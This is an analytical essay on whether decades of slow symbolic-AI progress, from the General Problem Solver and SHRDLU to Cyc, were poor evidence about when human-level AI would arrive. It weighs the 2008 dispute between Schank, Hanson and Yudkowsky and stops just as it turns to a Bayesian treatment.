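# Whether the slow progress of symbolic AI before 2010 was a misleading signal about how close human-level AI was

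## What symbolic AI achieved and where it stalled, 1956 to 2010

Artificial intelligence got its name and its first organised community at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1956. For most of the next fifty years, the field's leading method was to write by hand symbols that stood for things in the world and rules for manipulating them. These programs proved theorems, beat strong chess players and configured computers for customers. By 2010, none had anything like the general competence of an ordinary adult.

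People disagreed about what that record meant. Some researchers who had spent their careers in the field concluded that machines with human abilities were generations away. Others, mainly around the Singularity Institute, a small Californian research group, replied that the visible record of AI programs was poor evidence about the date. Judging which of them reasoned better requires knowing what the programs did, because progress was slow in only part of that record.

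Symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI", is built from explicit symbols and hand-written rules that a program searches or reasons over. Its main rival is the neural network, a program of many simple connected units whose connection strengths come from training rather than from a programmer. Human-level AI is a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is one system able to learn and act across most domains, and in practice the two terms are near-synonyms. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats them that way, using "AI" in its old sense of a machine with human-comparable cognitive performance and suggesting "AGI" as the less ambiguous term.

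How one defines intelligence affects how much progress one sees. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as the ability to adapt to an environment while short of both knowledge and resources. This definition implies judging a system by how much it can learn to do rather than by what it can do today. By that standard, a champion chess program that can never learn draughts represents almost no progress, although it would count as one skill on a checklist of human abilities.

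### States, operators and the explosion

A puzzle shows how a symbolic program works. The task is to measure exactly two litres using a tap, a four-litre jug and a three-litre jug, both unmarked. The program represents each state as a pair of numbers, the litres in the large jug and the litres in the small one, starting from (0, 0). Six operators turn one state into another. They fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The goal is any state containing a 2.

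The program then grows a tree. Only two operators change (0, 0), and they lead to (4, 0) and (0, 3). Those two states lead to three new ones, (4, 3), (1, 3) and (3, 0). The next layer adds (1, 0) and (3, 3). From (3, 3), pouring the small jug into the large one until the large one is full gives (4, 2), with two litres left in the small jug. The plan, traced back along the branch, is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, then fill the small jug and pour again.

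The same procedure runs when the states are chess positions or lines of a proof, which is a large part of why the founders thought they had found something general. But the jug problem is easy because only fourteen states can arise. Suppose a problem offers ten choices at each step and the solution takes twelve steps. The tree then has 10^12 paths, and a computer that checks a million paths a second needs about eleven and a half days to check them all. At fifteen steps it needs about thirty-two years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps deeper in the same time.

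This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Researchers fought it with heuristics, rules of thumb that discard unpromising branches. If a heuristic cuts ten choices to three at each step, twelve steps give 531,441 paths, which a computer can search in under a second. So a symbolic program was about as good as its heuristics, which people had to supply.

### Three programs that worked, within limits

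Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began the General Problem Solver in 1957. A user supplied the states, the operators, and a table matching each kind of difference between a state and the goal to the operators that reduce it. The program built a sequence of steps by comparing its current state with the goal and picking an operator that would remove a difference. If that operator did not yet apply, the program made clearing the obstacle a new goal. By the end of the 1960s it had solved eleven kinds of problems, nearly all of them puzzles or formal exercises such as logic proofs and the Tower of Hanoi.

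The General Problem Solver struggled for two reasons. Combinatorial explosion set in again on anything much longer than a puzzle. Also, most of the work in solving a real problem is deciding what the states and differences are, and a person had done that before the program started. Wang cites the program as an example of the kind of generality he does not want, which treats every problem the same way. He prefers a system that starts without assumptions about its domain and learns about it from experience.

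SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, looked much more like understanding. Users typed English commands and questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids, and the program moved the blocks and typed replies. When a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it prompted the user to specify which one. When a user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, the reply identified the block that the program took "it" to mean. It could also report how many blocks were outside the box, and whether any of those was narrower than a block the user had mentioned several commands earlier.

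The evidence for SHRDLU was mostly its transcripts, and people read a lot into them. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, a later essay on the episode, argues that the optimism was reasonable at the time. Insiders knew how simple the program was, and they inferred from its performance that understanding must be simple too. I find no obvious flaw in that inference as of 1970, apart from the small sample.

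SHRDLU's method did not carry over to larger worlds. Every word it handled had an exact meaning in a world of little more than blocks and a box, all written by Winograd himself. He moved to Stanford in 1973 and planned a series of books on language, but only the first volume, on syntax, appeared. A reader's comment under the SHRDLU essay quotes his later view that communication succeeds only when the listener has real intelligence.

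By then the field was turning to narrower work, which made money. An expert system stores a specialist's know-how as if-then rules. The first commercial success was R1, later renamed XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to turn customers' orders into workable computer configurations. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a review of the history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with another 500 in development.

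XCON could do this because Digital's product catalogue contained nearly everything relevant to the task. This reliance on the catalogue also limited it, because someone had to write new rules for each new product, and the program learned nothing from the orders it processed. Its success did not show that the underlying science had advanced. In a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Marvin Minsky of MIT and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that expert systems ran largely on twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical.

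### Brittleness, and the knowledge nobody writes down

Researchers call such rule-based programs brittle because they work well on the cases their designers foresaw but fail abruptly on others. When a case falls outside its rules, the program has no other way to handle it.

Wang traces part of the problem to how these programs defined concepts. Many used a list of conditions that a thing either meets or fails. Psychologists had long ago dropped that account of human categories, except as a rough approximation. Such definitions suit a simple, unchanging world but work poorly when something unexpected happens.

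People fall back on common sense, and there is an enormous amount of it. Davis and Marcus (2015) open a survey of the problem by asking whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Lenat (1995) gives the subtler example that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. A programmer cannot simply copy such facts out of a book. Lenat points out that textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, are unlikely to contain them, because stating them to another person would be confusing or insulting.

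Understanding language constantly requires this knowledge. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet. Readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but if "head" is changed to "roof", they take it to mean the barn's. Grammar doesn't settle the question, so readers rely on knowing that horses have heads and barns have roofs. A program without these facts can't reliably work out what "its" refers to.

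### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who had built some of the best-known symbolic programs of the 1970s, decided that missing common sense was the central problem, and in 1984 he started Cyc to type it in. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the first plan was to encode the knowledge in 400 sample articles. The staff looked for places where a writer had relied on the reader's common sense, wrote the missing fact in formal logic, and then generalised it as far as possible. An example about a wet horse led to the fact that animals have heads, and then to the facts that an animal has only one head, that two animals do not share one, and that an animal keeps the same one for life.

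Cyc's staff saved a great deal of labour by using general rules. Writing a separate rule for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as one stating that no moose is a mouse, would have taken on the order of a hundred million rules. The staff instead loaded the biological classification and added one rule to assume that two groups do not overlap unless one falls within the other.

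Lenat and Marcus give an example in which a program must deduce whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Its rules state, among other things, that people love their children, a daughter is a child, a first step is a significant accomplishment, a loved one's accomplishment makes you happy, and happy people smile. The program starts from the assumption that the person is not smiling and combines rules two at a time until it derives a contradiction. It therefore concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps also serves as an explanation.

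But almost every such rule is true only by default, so each added step makes a conclusion less certain. If each step of a hundred-step argument holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the conclusion holds about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus concede that long chains of reasoning have this general problem. Cyc partly addresses it by collecting arguments for and against a conclusion, each with its sources.

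The bigger difficulty was speed, because Cyc's staff wanted a logic as expressive as English, and no known general method reasons quickly in such a logic. They added special-purpose reasoners, each fast on one type of problem, such as following chains of "is located in", solving quadratic equations or balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It used a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat says in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, so the team had switched it off about ten years earlier. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Symbolic AI had run into the combinatorial explosion again, thirty years after the first time, and the workaround was again to have people write more heuristics.

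Lenat and Marcus put the total effort on Cyc at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of hand-written assertions. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) gives about 30 million assertions and $200 million, or less than seven dollars per assertion. Entering common sense by hand was affordable, at least on this scale, but it didn't produce the result Lenat expected. According to Liu, Lenat thought that once Cyc held enough knowledge, it would start learning for itself by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. He repeatedly predicted that this breakthrough was close, and it never came.

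Lenat's account is more favourable. He and Marcus describe a system that answers a vast range of commonsense questions almost instantly on a laptop, and they propose pairing it with language models to make the models more trustworthy. Outsiders have had little means of checking these claims. Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, in a passage quoted in *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016). *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this closedness may be why Cyc's philosophy never spread through AI research. Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies,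 a useful application that fell well short of general intelligence.

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) are sympathetic to symbolic AI, and in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* they propose building a successor to Cyc. They grant that many of Cyc's original uses, including translation, speech understanding and information retrieval, have advanced a great deal, and they credit much of the advance to neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs (large databases of simple facts about entities). They also maintain that researchers have not conclusively settled how far AI can get without an explicit store of common sense. That may be right, but it is a much smaller claim than the one Lenat set out to prove.

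Cyc ran for four decades with a staff of about fifty, so a lack of patience or steady work cannot explain why this version of symbolic AI stalled.

### Predictions, critics and money

Early forecasts were bold. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, and that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science around 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

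Muehlhauser, who tracked down the originals, thinks two of the most quoted forecasts deserve less weight. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but the same passage predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of job, including some problem solving. The other forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which reported that Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article was unreliable in other ways too. It described the Stanford robot Shakey as nearly ready to roam the moon, when Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

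Not everyone was optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. Whether forecasters as a group have habitually predicted dates that were too early is a separate question, which a few famous quotations can't settle.

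The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* grew into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus argued that people play chess and hold conversations by sensing which features of a situation matter and tolerating ambiguity that the context will clear up, rather than by searching lists of possibilities. AI researchers mostly ignored him. Muehlhauser judges his criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues also find Dreyfus prescient, but note that by any reasonable standard of the time, the Dartmouth group should have been the more reliable forecasters.

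Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but Muehlhauser reads him as meaning a computer programmed with symbolic techniques. On that reading, Dreyfus was right about symbolic methods and left open whether other methods could succeed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had drawn the same distinction in 1961. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a different sort of machine, in which no single component has an easily described job.

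Governments cut AI funding after these disappointments. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not expected soon, and the US government cancelled its support for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a report on AI to the British government, which then ended support for the research in all but two universities. DARPA, the American military research agency, cut its AI funding at around the same time. Many histories call this the first "AI winter", though Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of the field, remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

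The second collapse followed the expert-systems boom. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Some senior researchers had expected trouble, and at a 1984 panel Drew McDermott warned of an "AI Winter" if expectations ran too high. From 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and funders reduced their support. The Japanese government's ten-year Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981 as a plan to build intelligent computers, ended without producing them.

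Muehlhauser argues that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software. He knows of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from computing power. The history therefore contains one clear wave of failed predictions about general intelligence, from roughly 1956 to 1973, followed by a business bubble in the 1980s.

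### What did get better

Over the same decades, some symbolic programs improved a great deal. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, though how much of that improvement came from faster hardware is a separate question. In 1996 a theorem prover at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, went from moving Shakey between rooms to running a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1, for a short experiment in 1999. Solvers for logical constraints had once struggled with small puzzles, but by the 2000s they were checking the designs of commercial computer chips.

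All of these are closed tasks, meaning that a person can state the whole problem in advance, every legal move is exactly defined, and the program can test whether it has succeeded. Over decades, better heuristics and faster machines greatly improved programs' performance on such tasks.

Vision, everyday language and common sense do not come in that form. No one could list the conditions under which a patch of pixels is a cat, and Cyc did not get far toward common sense by listing facts about things like horses. Speech recognition and translation did improve before 2010, largely through statistical methods that estimated probabilities from recordings and translated texts rather than through hand-written rules. In 2006, Wang reported that AI's subfields had made remarkable progress but had not produced a thinking machine, and that many people had given up on ever building one.

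## The two readings of the record, and the dispute of 2008

In January 2008 the website Edge asked a group of scientists and writers what they had changed their minds about. Roger Schank, who had spent much of his career trying to get programs to understand stories, chose artificial intelligence. In *AI?*, Schank (2008) recalled that when reporters asked about the field's prospects in the 1970s and 1980s, he always promised machines as smart as people within his lifetime. It had seemed a safe answer because no one could ever tell him he was wrong. Now he was a lot older and the field was "barely closer", and he no longer expected such machines in his lifetime or his grandson's.

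Most of the essay explains what Schank thought had gone wrong. Early researchers took chess and formal problem solving as their models of intelligence, though only some people are good at chess and people are not methodical planners. People learn constantly, and each new experience reminds them of old ones through an unconscious way of indexing memories. Schank blamed the failure of expert systems on the attempt to write rules for a process that nobody can describe. He pointed out that human experts get faster as they learn more, while expert systems got slower with more rules. He thought a machine with human intelligence would need intuitions, goals of its own and even dreams. He believed AI could build "specialized intelligences" instead, such as one with knowledge of every shipping accident in history and why it happened.

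Nearly all of this is a complaint about hand-written rules. It fits Cyc, whose staff gave up on their general theorem prover because it kept running out of time. But it doesn't explain why a machine that learned from experience should take three generations. Schank's main support for the long date was his remark about how little closer the field had come.

### The old-timers' case

Robin Hanson, an economist, quoted Schank that spring on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. Hanson wrote that Schank's view was close to the one he himself had reached after nine years in AI research. He made an exception for "uploads", programs copied from a scanned human brain, which might work without anyone understanding how intelligence is put together.

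Hanson also reported hearing from Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, that Brooks and Peter Norvig of Google had tried without much success to explain this standard "old-timers" view at a recent Singularity Summit, a conference about machines surpassing human intelligence. This is Brooks's opinion at second hand and Norvig's at third hand, so it is weak evidence of what either man thought about dates.

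After readers asked what the old-timers believed, Hanson added a short statement of it. Laid out as premises, the veterans' view is:

1. Human-level AI mostly requires a very large number of small innovations.
2. Researchers have a rough sense of how fast those innovations arrive, and they arrive slowly.
3. Researchers also have a rough sense of how many are needed, and a great many are still missing.
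4. Therefore human-level AI is a long way off.

Hanson said that people who look for large innovations mostly rediscover old ideas, which add little compared with the accumulation of small innovations. He thought the typical old-timer gave only moderate weight to a shortage of computing power.

A veteran who has watched innovations arrive for thirty years is in a good position to know how fast they come, but the number still missing is much harder to know. Suppose the field had collected 200 small innovations in fifty years. At the same pace, human-level AI would take another fifty years if it needs 400 innovations in total, and another 950 years if it needs 4,000. Nobody had built a human-level system and counted what went into it, so veterans had to estimate the total from how incomplete current programs felt.

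The claim about small innovations has better support. Chess programs and the solvers that check chip designs improved over decades through better heuristics, helped by faster machines. Cyc is harder to reconcile with the claim. It was about as pure an attempt to accumulate small improvements as anyone has made, with staff continually adding rules and special-purpose reasoners, but the breakthrough Lenat expected never came. The record up to 2008 fits two explanations, since a veteran could argue that Cyc needed many more small improvements and a believer in large innovations could argue that it lacked a large one.

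Other veterans agreed that progress had been poor but explained it differently. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) describes a panel at MIT where founders of the field and of cognitive science harshly assessed the previous few decades. Marvin Minsky suggested that people might wonder why there were no robots to fix the damaged Japanese reactors. The panellists wanted the field to return to its early style of research, which was driven more by curiosity than by narrow applications. If they were right, progress was slow partly because of what researchers had chosen to work on, and a forecaster who projects that pace forward has to assume that researchers will keep making the same choice.

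Hanson mainly doubted that someone would soon write software able to improve itself so fast that, within a few months, humanity's fate would depend on whether the software was friendly. A person could reject that scenario and still expect human-level AI within thirty years. Hanson and Yudkowsky's much longer debate in late 2008 was mostly about the speed of such self-improvement, so not every argument in it was about when AI would arrive.

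### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered on 31 May 2008 in a post called *A Premature Word on AI*. He asked what Schank thought he knew about research that nobody had done yet, and how he thought he knew it. Schank would seem to need to know what the best solution was before he could say how long it must take.

Yudkowsky suspected that Schank's forecasts had followed his mood, and that he had promised machines as smart as people when he was young and hopeful, then specialised programs when he was older and disappointed. He took Schank's remark about a "safe answer" as an admission of carelessness. Hanson thought this was unfair, because Schank was criticising his younger self and may well have dropped the habit. Hanson seems right about this, but Yudkowsky could still point out that Schank had given almost no reasoning for the new date.

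AI feels very hard to someone who has no idea how to build it. Yudkowsky's more important argument was that such a person should spread their forecast widely across both early and late dates. He argued that confidently predicting a very long wait because the problem feels hard treats ignorance as knowledge. He contrasted AI with building a star out of hydrogen atoms. Physicists understand stars well enough to say that building one in the obvious way would take an enormous amount of work, but nobody understood intelligence well enough to say the same about AI.

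One reader asked why the problem's difficulty wasn't a reason to doubt that AI would come soon, if the problem was as extraordinarily difficult as Yudkowsky said. The difficulty does give some reason for doubt. A forecast spread evenly over the next two hundred years gives AI only a 5% chance of arriving in the next ten. Yudkowsky's argument leaves no grounds for confidence that AI is a century away, but that isn't a reason to expect it in twenty years.

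Some people on his side of the dispute were fairly cautious. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, ran a special issue on the singularity that June and listed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as a "true believer" who expected it within thirty years. Bostrom objected that the same feature had correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%.

Yudkowsky also had a different idea of progress. To him it meant understanding something that had seemed mysterious, and his two examples were probability theory and Judea Pearl's work on representing causes with graphs. Researchers who lacked these ideas had kept inventing special logics for uncertainty and for exceptions, each more complicated than the last. By this measure, a decade could produce an important advance without producing an impressive program. Yudkowsky said the two insights were far from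 sufficient for general AI. He quoted John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, who had joked that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. Yudkowsky's own version dropped the Manhattan Project, because he thought secrecy ruled out using that many people, and added 1.5 Maxwells and 0.2 of a Faraday.

Yudkowsky had already addressed overconfidence about AI in a chapter on AI as a danger to humanity, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He opened the draft by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it (Yudkowsky, 2006). That warning applies to anyone who thinks they can count the missing insights, including people who think only a few are missing.

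### The prerequisites argument

Yudkowsky's point about ignorance would hold even if nothing useful had happened anywhere since 1956. The prerequisites argument goes further, because it offers an explanation of why AI programs would look poor even while the work was going well:

1. A general mind needs many different parts.
2. A program with some parts missing shows little general ability, however good the other parts are.
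3. Other sciences were working out many of the parts while AI programs stood still.
4. Therefore the poor performance of AI programs says little about how much work remained.

Suppose a mind needs ten parts, each rated from 0 to 1, and its general ability is the product of the ten ratings. If nine parts are rated 0.9 and one is rated 0.01, ability is about 0.004, which an observer would call no progress at all. Improving the last part to 0.9 raises ability to about 0.35, roughly ninety times higher. If ability were instead the average of the ratings, the same improvement would raise it only from 0.81 to 0.90, and observers would have seen most of the progress years earlier.

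Much of the disagreement is about whether innovations more nearly add up or multiply. The veterans' view assumes that they add up, so poor performance means that few of them have arrived. But if they multiply, performance can be poor whether few or nearly all of them have arrived.

But a flat record is also consistent with AI being far off. With five good parts and five rated 0.01, ability is less than one part in ten billion, which in practice an observer couldn't tell apart from 0.004. The record would look flat whether nine, five or two of the parts were good. So even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that the record is weak evidence. To conclude that AI was near, someone would need separate evidence that most of the parts existed.

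A field that has nine of the ten parts it needs can also be far from finished. Suppose ten groups start work at the same time, one on each part. Each group has the same fixed chance of succeeding each year, and a part takes twenty years on average. The ninth part then arrives after about 39 years on average and the tenth after about 59, so a field with nine parts would typically still have about a third of the total wait ahead of it.

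The most doubtful premise is that little progress shows until nearly every part is present. Parts of a mind are often useful alone. Speech recognition improved before 2010 through statistical methods, and customers could buy it before any machine had common sense. If other sciences were supplying parts, at least some narrow tasks should have shown visible gains, and some did. The strict multiplying picture is therefore too extreme. It may still fairly describe general ability, because perfecting a program's speech transcription brings it no closer to planning a holiday.

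### Were other sciences supplying the parts?

In the 2000s, people made versions of this argument that relied on one or two sciences. Bats (2005), in *Singularity FAQ for Dummies*, wrote that the software for AI would arrive once people had reverse-engineered the human brain. He said that researchers already thoroughly understood several brain regions, and that extrapolations showed the reverse-engineering would be finished by 2030. He added that AI could come well before then, since its builders would not need to understand everything about the brain. A post from the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with future technologies, said that several fields contributed to AI, "such as neuroscience", and that all of them were progressing rapidly.

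Yudkowsky's contribution in May 2008 was about probability and causality, and it used human evolution as evidence of what was possible. He had tried to build more on evolutionary psychology in a 2002 chapter about how general intelligence is organised, written for the essay collection *Artificial General Intelligence*, but he later wrote that he no longer considered the chapter's theory useful for building an AI from scratch. According to the collection's preface, the general problem is much more interdisciplinary than narrow AI, and the related fields include psychology, neuroscience and biology. This supports the claim that the parts might come from many fields, but the preface does not state that those fields had been supplying them.

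None of these texts combines cognitive science, probability and information theory, and evolutionary psychology into one argument about when AI would arrive. The three-part argument is best treated as a composite of claims made by different people. It still deserves an answer, but it should not be attributed as a whole to Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute.

The sharpest denial that neuroscience was supplying anything came two years before the dispute, in Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for *Skeptic* magazine. Kassan adopted another observer's description of neuroscience as making "antiprogress", in which more information leaves people knowing less. He reported that the estimated number of neurons in the brain had risen over thirty years from between three and ten billion to 100 billion. He also wrote that glial cells outnumber neurons nine to one, and that scientists had assumed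 they were only structural support until a 2004 report contradicted this. Researchers had studied the nervous system of a tiny worm for about forty years and mapped its roughly three hundred neurons, but no one had produced a working computer model of it.

"Antiprogress" is the wrong word for this, because finding out that glial cells do something is an advance. But Kassan had noticed a real difficulty for the prerequisites argument. Scientists who set out to supply ten parts may discover that they need twenty, and so end up with more parts than before but a smaller share of the total. Anyone who says that nine parts out of ten exist is claiming to know that the list of parts is complete, and in 2008 nobody could know that.

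Kassan's own estimate of the remaining work assumed that a program simulating the cerebral cortex would need at least one line of code for each of a thousand trillion connections between neurons. That would make the program 25 million times larger than Microsoft Windows, and he put the chance of completing it at effectively zero. He granted that the program might be simple, with all the complexity in the data, but he was wrong to think this distinction unimportant. Engineers have to write and debug code, whereas a training procedure can set the numbers in a neural network without anyone choosing them. He had in effect estimated the work of building a brain the way Lenat's staff built Cyc.

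Cognitive psychology was also less independent of AI than the argument requires. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby recount that the two fields grew up together and that the questions driving them became deeply intertwined. Efforts to build intelligent machines had begun with a cultural standard that equated intelligence with general problem solving. If that standard misled AI researchers, it probably misled some psychologists too, so a stall in one field is weak evidence of trouble in the other.

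The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the idea of prerequisites for the opposite purpose. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that his most important reason for not spending his life worrying about the singularity was that nobody yet knew how to answer vastly easier prerequisite questions. He gave the same reason for not spending his life on P versus NP, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This is a sensible rule for choosing research projects, but it is weaker as a forecast, because engineers sometimes get a thing to work before theorists can answer the easier questions about why it works.

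### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky thought the best evidence about large and small innovations came from biology. Human brains evolved without any selection for inventing guns or space shuttles, yet people invented both. He argued that if there were no deep principles of general problem-solving, humans could not have gained such a sudden advantage over other animals, because they would have had to slowly evolve swords, then guns. In his view, AI researchers who struggled to write one special-purpose program after another were in the same position as evolution before humans. They would be wrong to conclude from this experience that general-purpose systems were impossible, because humans are such systems.

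The fossil record of human evolution also seemed to him to contradict the idea that reaching human intelligence takes exponentially more processing power or programming effort, even for a process as blind as natural selection. The timescales give this some support, since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, which is about 1% of the time animals have had nervous systems.

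A commenter replied that the other 99% mattered. Anyone observing the earth would have seen animals get better at modelling the world over hundreds of millions of years, and then culture accumulate over a hundred thousand years of human lives. Someone looking at a trilobite, a sea creature that died out before the dinosaurs appeared, could reasonably have said that human intelligence was unlikely to appear very soon, without calling it impossible. Another commenter argued that anatomically modern humans had lived for about 150,000 years without a hint of culture, so human generality must be rather marginal. Archaeologists have found beads and engravings that shorten this period, but modern technology certainly came long after modern skulls.

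The trilobite objection damages Yudkowsky's case less than it first appears to, because the prerequisites argument predicts a very long build-up that produces nothing like a civilisation, followed by a rapid change. The objection does undermine any attempt to use the comparison to predict when human-level AI would arrive, since no one could say whether the AI programs of 2008 corresponded to trilobites or to apes.

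The comparison is also limited because natural selection cannot store up components for later use, so each change in our ancestors' brains had to be useful at the time, or at least harmless. Animals with only some of the parts of a human mind managed very well. Their success fits better with the idea that a partial mind shows plenty of competence, but not the kind needed to build space shuttles, than with the idea that it shows no competence.

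Hanson offered a way to accept the evolutionary evidence without giving up the veterans' view. He suggested that human behaviour might need a few large innovations and many small ones, and that our immediate primate ancestors might have lacked at least one of the large ones. AI researchers might already have all the large ones and lack only small ones. The veterans would then be right about what was holding them back, even though humans had appeared suddenly. Yudkowsky found it very odd to suppose that people already had all the major insights. He didn't understand some basic things in his own work on how a mind could reason about itself, and he knew of no one else who did. His position was stronger on this point, because researchers who had every major insight into intelligence should have been able to outline how it works, and by Schank's account they could not.

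### Would researchers have seen a breakthrough coming?

The most useful objection in the thread was that sudden gains had followed enormous amounts of gradual work, and that people could often describe the result in some detail beforehand. Ada Lovelace, for example, saw the potential of general-purpose computers in the nineteenth century, long before anyone could build one. The commenter who raised the objection accepted that sudden gains happen. Flight and eyes each evolved several times, and computers changed the world quickly once they existed. The commenter called such cases "sweet spots", where gradual improvement suddenly starts to bring much larger benefits.

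If human-level AI was close in 2008, someone should have been able to describe the breakthrough in more detail than "it uses Bayesian reasoning". The commenter suggested asking people such as Sebastian Thrun, whose self-driving cars relied on Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in. Thrun's field was making ordinary, steady progress, and people like him should have been able to sense a breakthrough if one was near.

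Yudkowsky's chapter contains a well-known counterexample, an expert who did not sense that a breakthrough was near. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the hope of getting useful power out of atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a working reactor.

However, Leo Szilard, a much less eminent physicist, read a report of Rutherford's remarks and within weeks had thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. He did not yet know which element would work, but the mechanism gave him a reason for optimism that other people could examine.

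Nobody in the 2008 thread offered a comparable mechanism for general intelligence. Yudkowsky named two insights, called them insufficient and said he didn't know the rest. This is evidence against human-level AI having been two or three years away, but much weaker evidence against its having been twenty or thirty years away. The first nuclear reactor was built nine years after nuclear power was dismissed as "moonshine", and most of the physicists involved could not have described the reactor at the start of that period.

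### Whether building AI teaches anyone when it will arrive

Hanson was at least as interested in whom to believe. Schank, Brooks and Norvig had far more experience of trying to build intelligent systems than Yudkowsky did. They might find it hard to put their reasons into words, but that is normal for experts, as Schank's own essay says. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was dismissing their judgement too easily.

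Yudkowsky compared most of the older researchers to formidable warriors with "hopelessly obsolete arms and armor". Hanson pointed out that they were still working and writing, and guessed that Yudkowsky would not apply the same rule to people younger than himself. Yudkowsky then conceded that Norvig was a separate case because his knowledge was thoroughly modern. Age was therefore not a reason to dismiss everyone on the opposing side.

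He also made a better argument, which separated what Schank had learned about the human mind from how he used it to predict the next several decades. People develop reliable judgement when they make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. AI researchers get that kind of practice with questions such as whether a program will handle a larger puzzle or whether a method will suit a new problem. They had no such practice in predicting when AI would reach human level, because it had never done so.

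Skill at building symbolic systems did not make long-range forecasts reliable. Schank's own record is an example. In 1984 he and Minsky said that expert systems ran largely on old techniques, and they were right about a technology they could inspect. But by his own account, Schank predicted machines as smart as people because no one could check the prediction. Lenat's record is similar. He was very good at building symbolic programs, and Kassan lists his predictions that Cyc would be adding to its own knowledge by reading online material by 1994 and would have knowledge of human breadth and depth by 2001. The veterans Hanson cited were too optimistic when young and may have overcorrected later.

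The views of Schank, Hanson and Brooks still deserve some weight. One commenter sensibly proposed that when you learn that a respected thinker disagrees with you, you should become somewhat more inclined to think both that this person is unreasonable about the subject and that you are wrong. All three had spent years watching promising ideas fail, and their agreement is modest evidence that no general method was about to succeed in 2008. A much later essay, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, concludes that people who expected no singularity were wrong but that their view was somewhat reasonable in the 2000s.

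Yudkowsky claimed some authority too. He said he would not argue with Thrun about mobile robots or with Norvig about search, but that questions about the singularity were at the direct centre of his own expertise. His objection to Schank also applies to him. He had thought about the subject for longer than most people, but he had never been able to check his forecasts against a singularity, and he had no more practice than Schank at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

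## How a record of slow progress is turned into a date

Schank and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much fifty years of slow progress should change estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. We can use Bayesian inference to express their disagreement in numbers.

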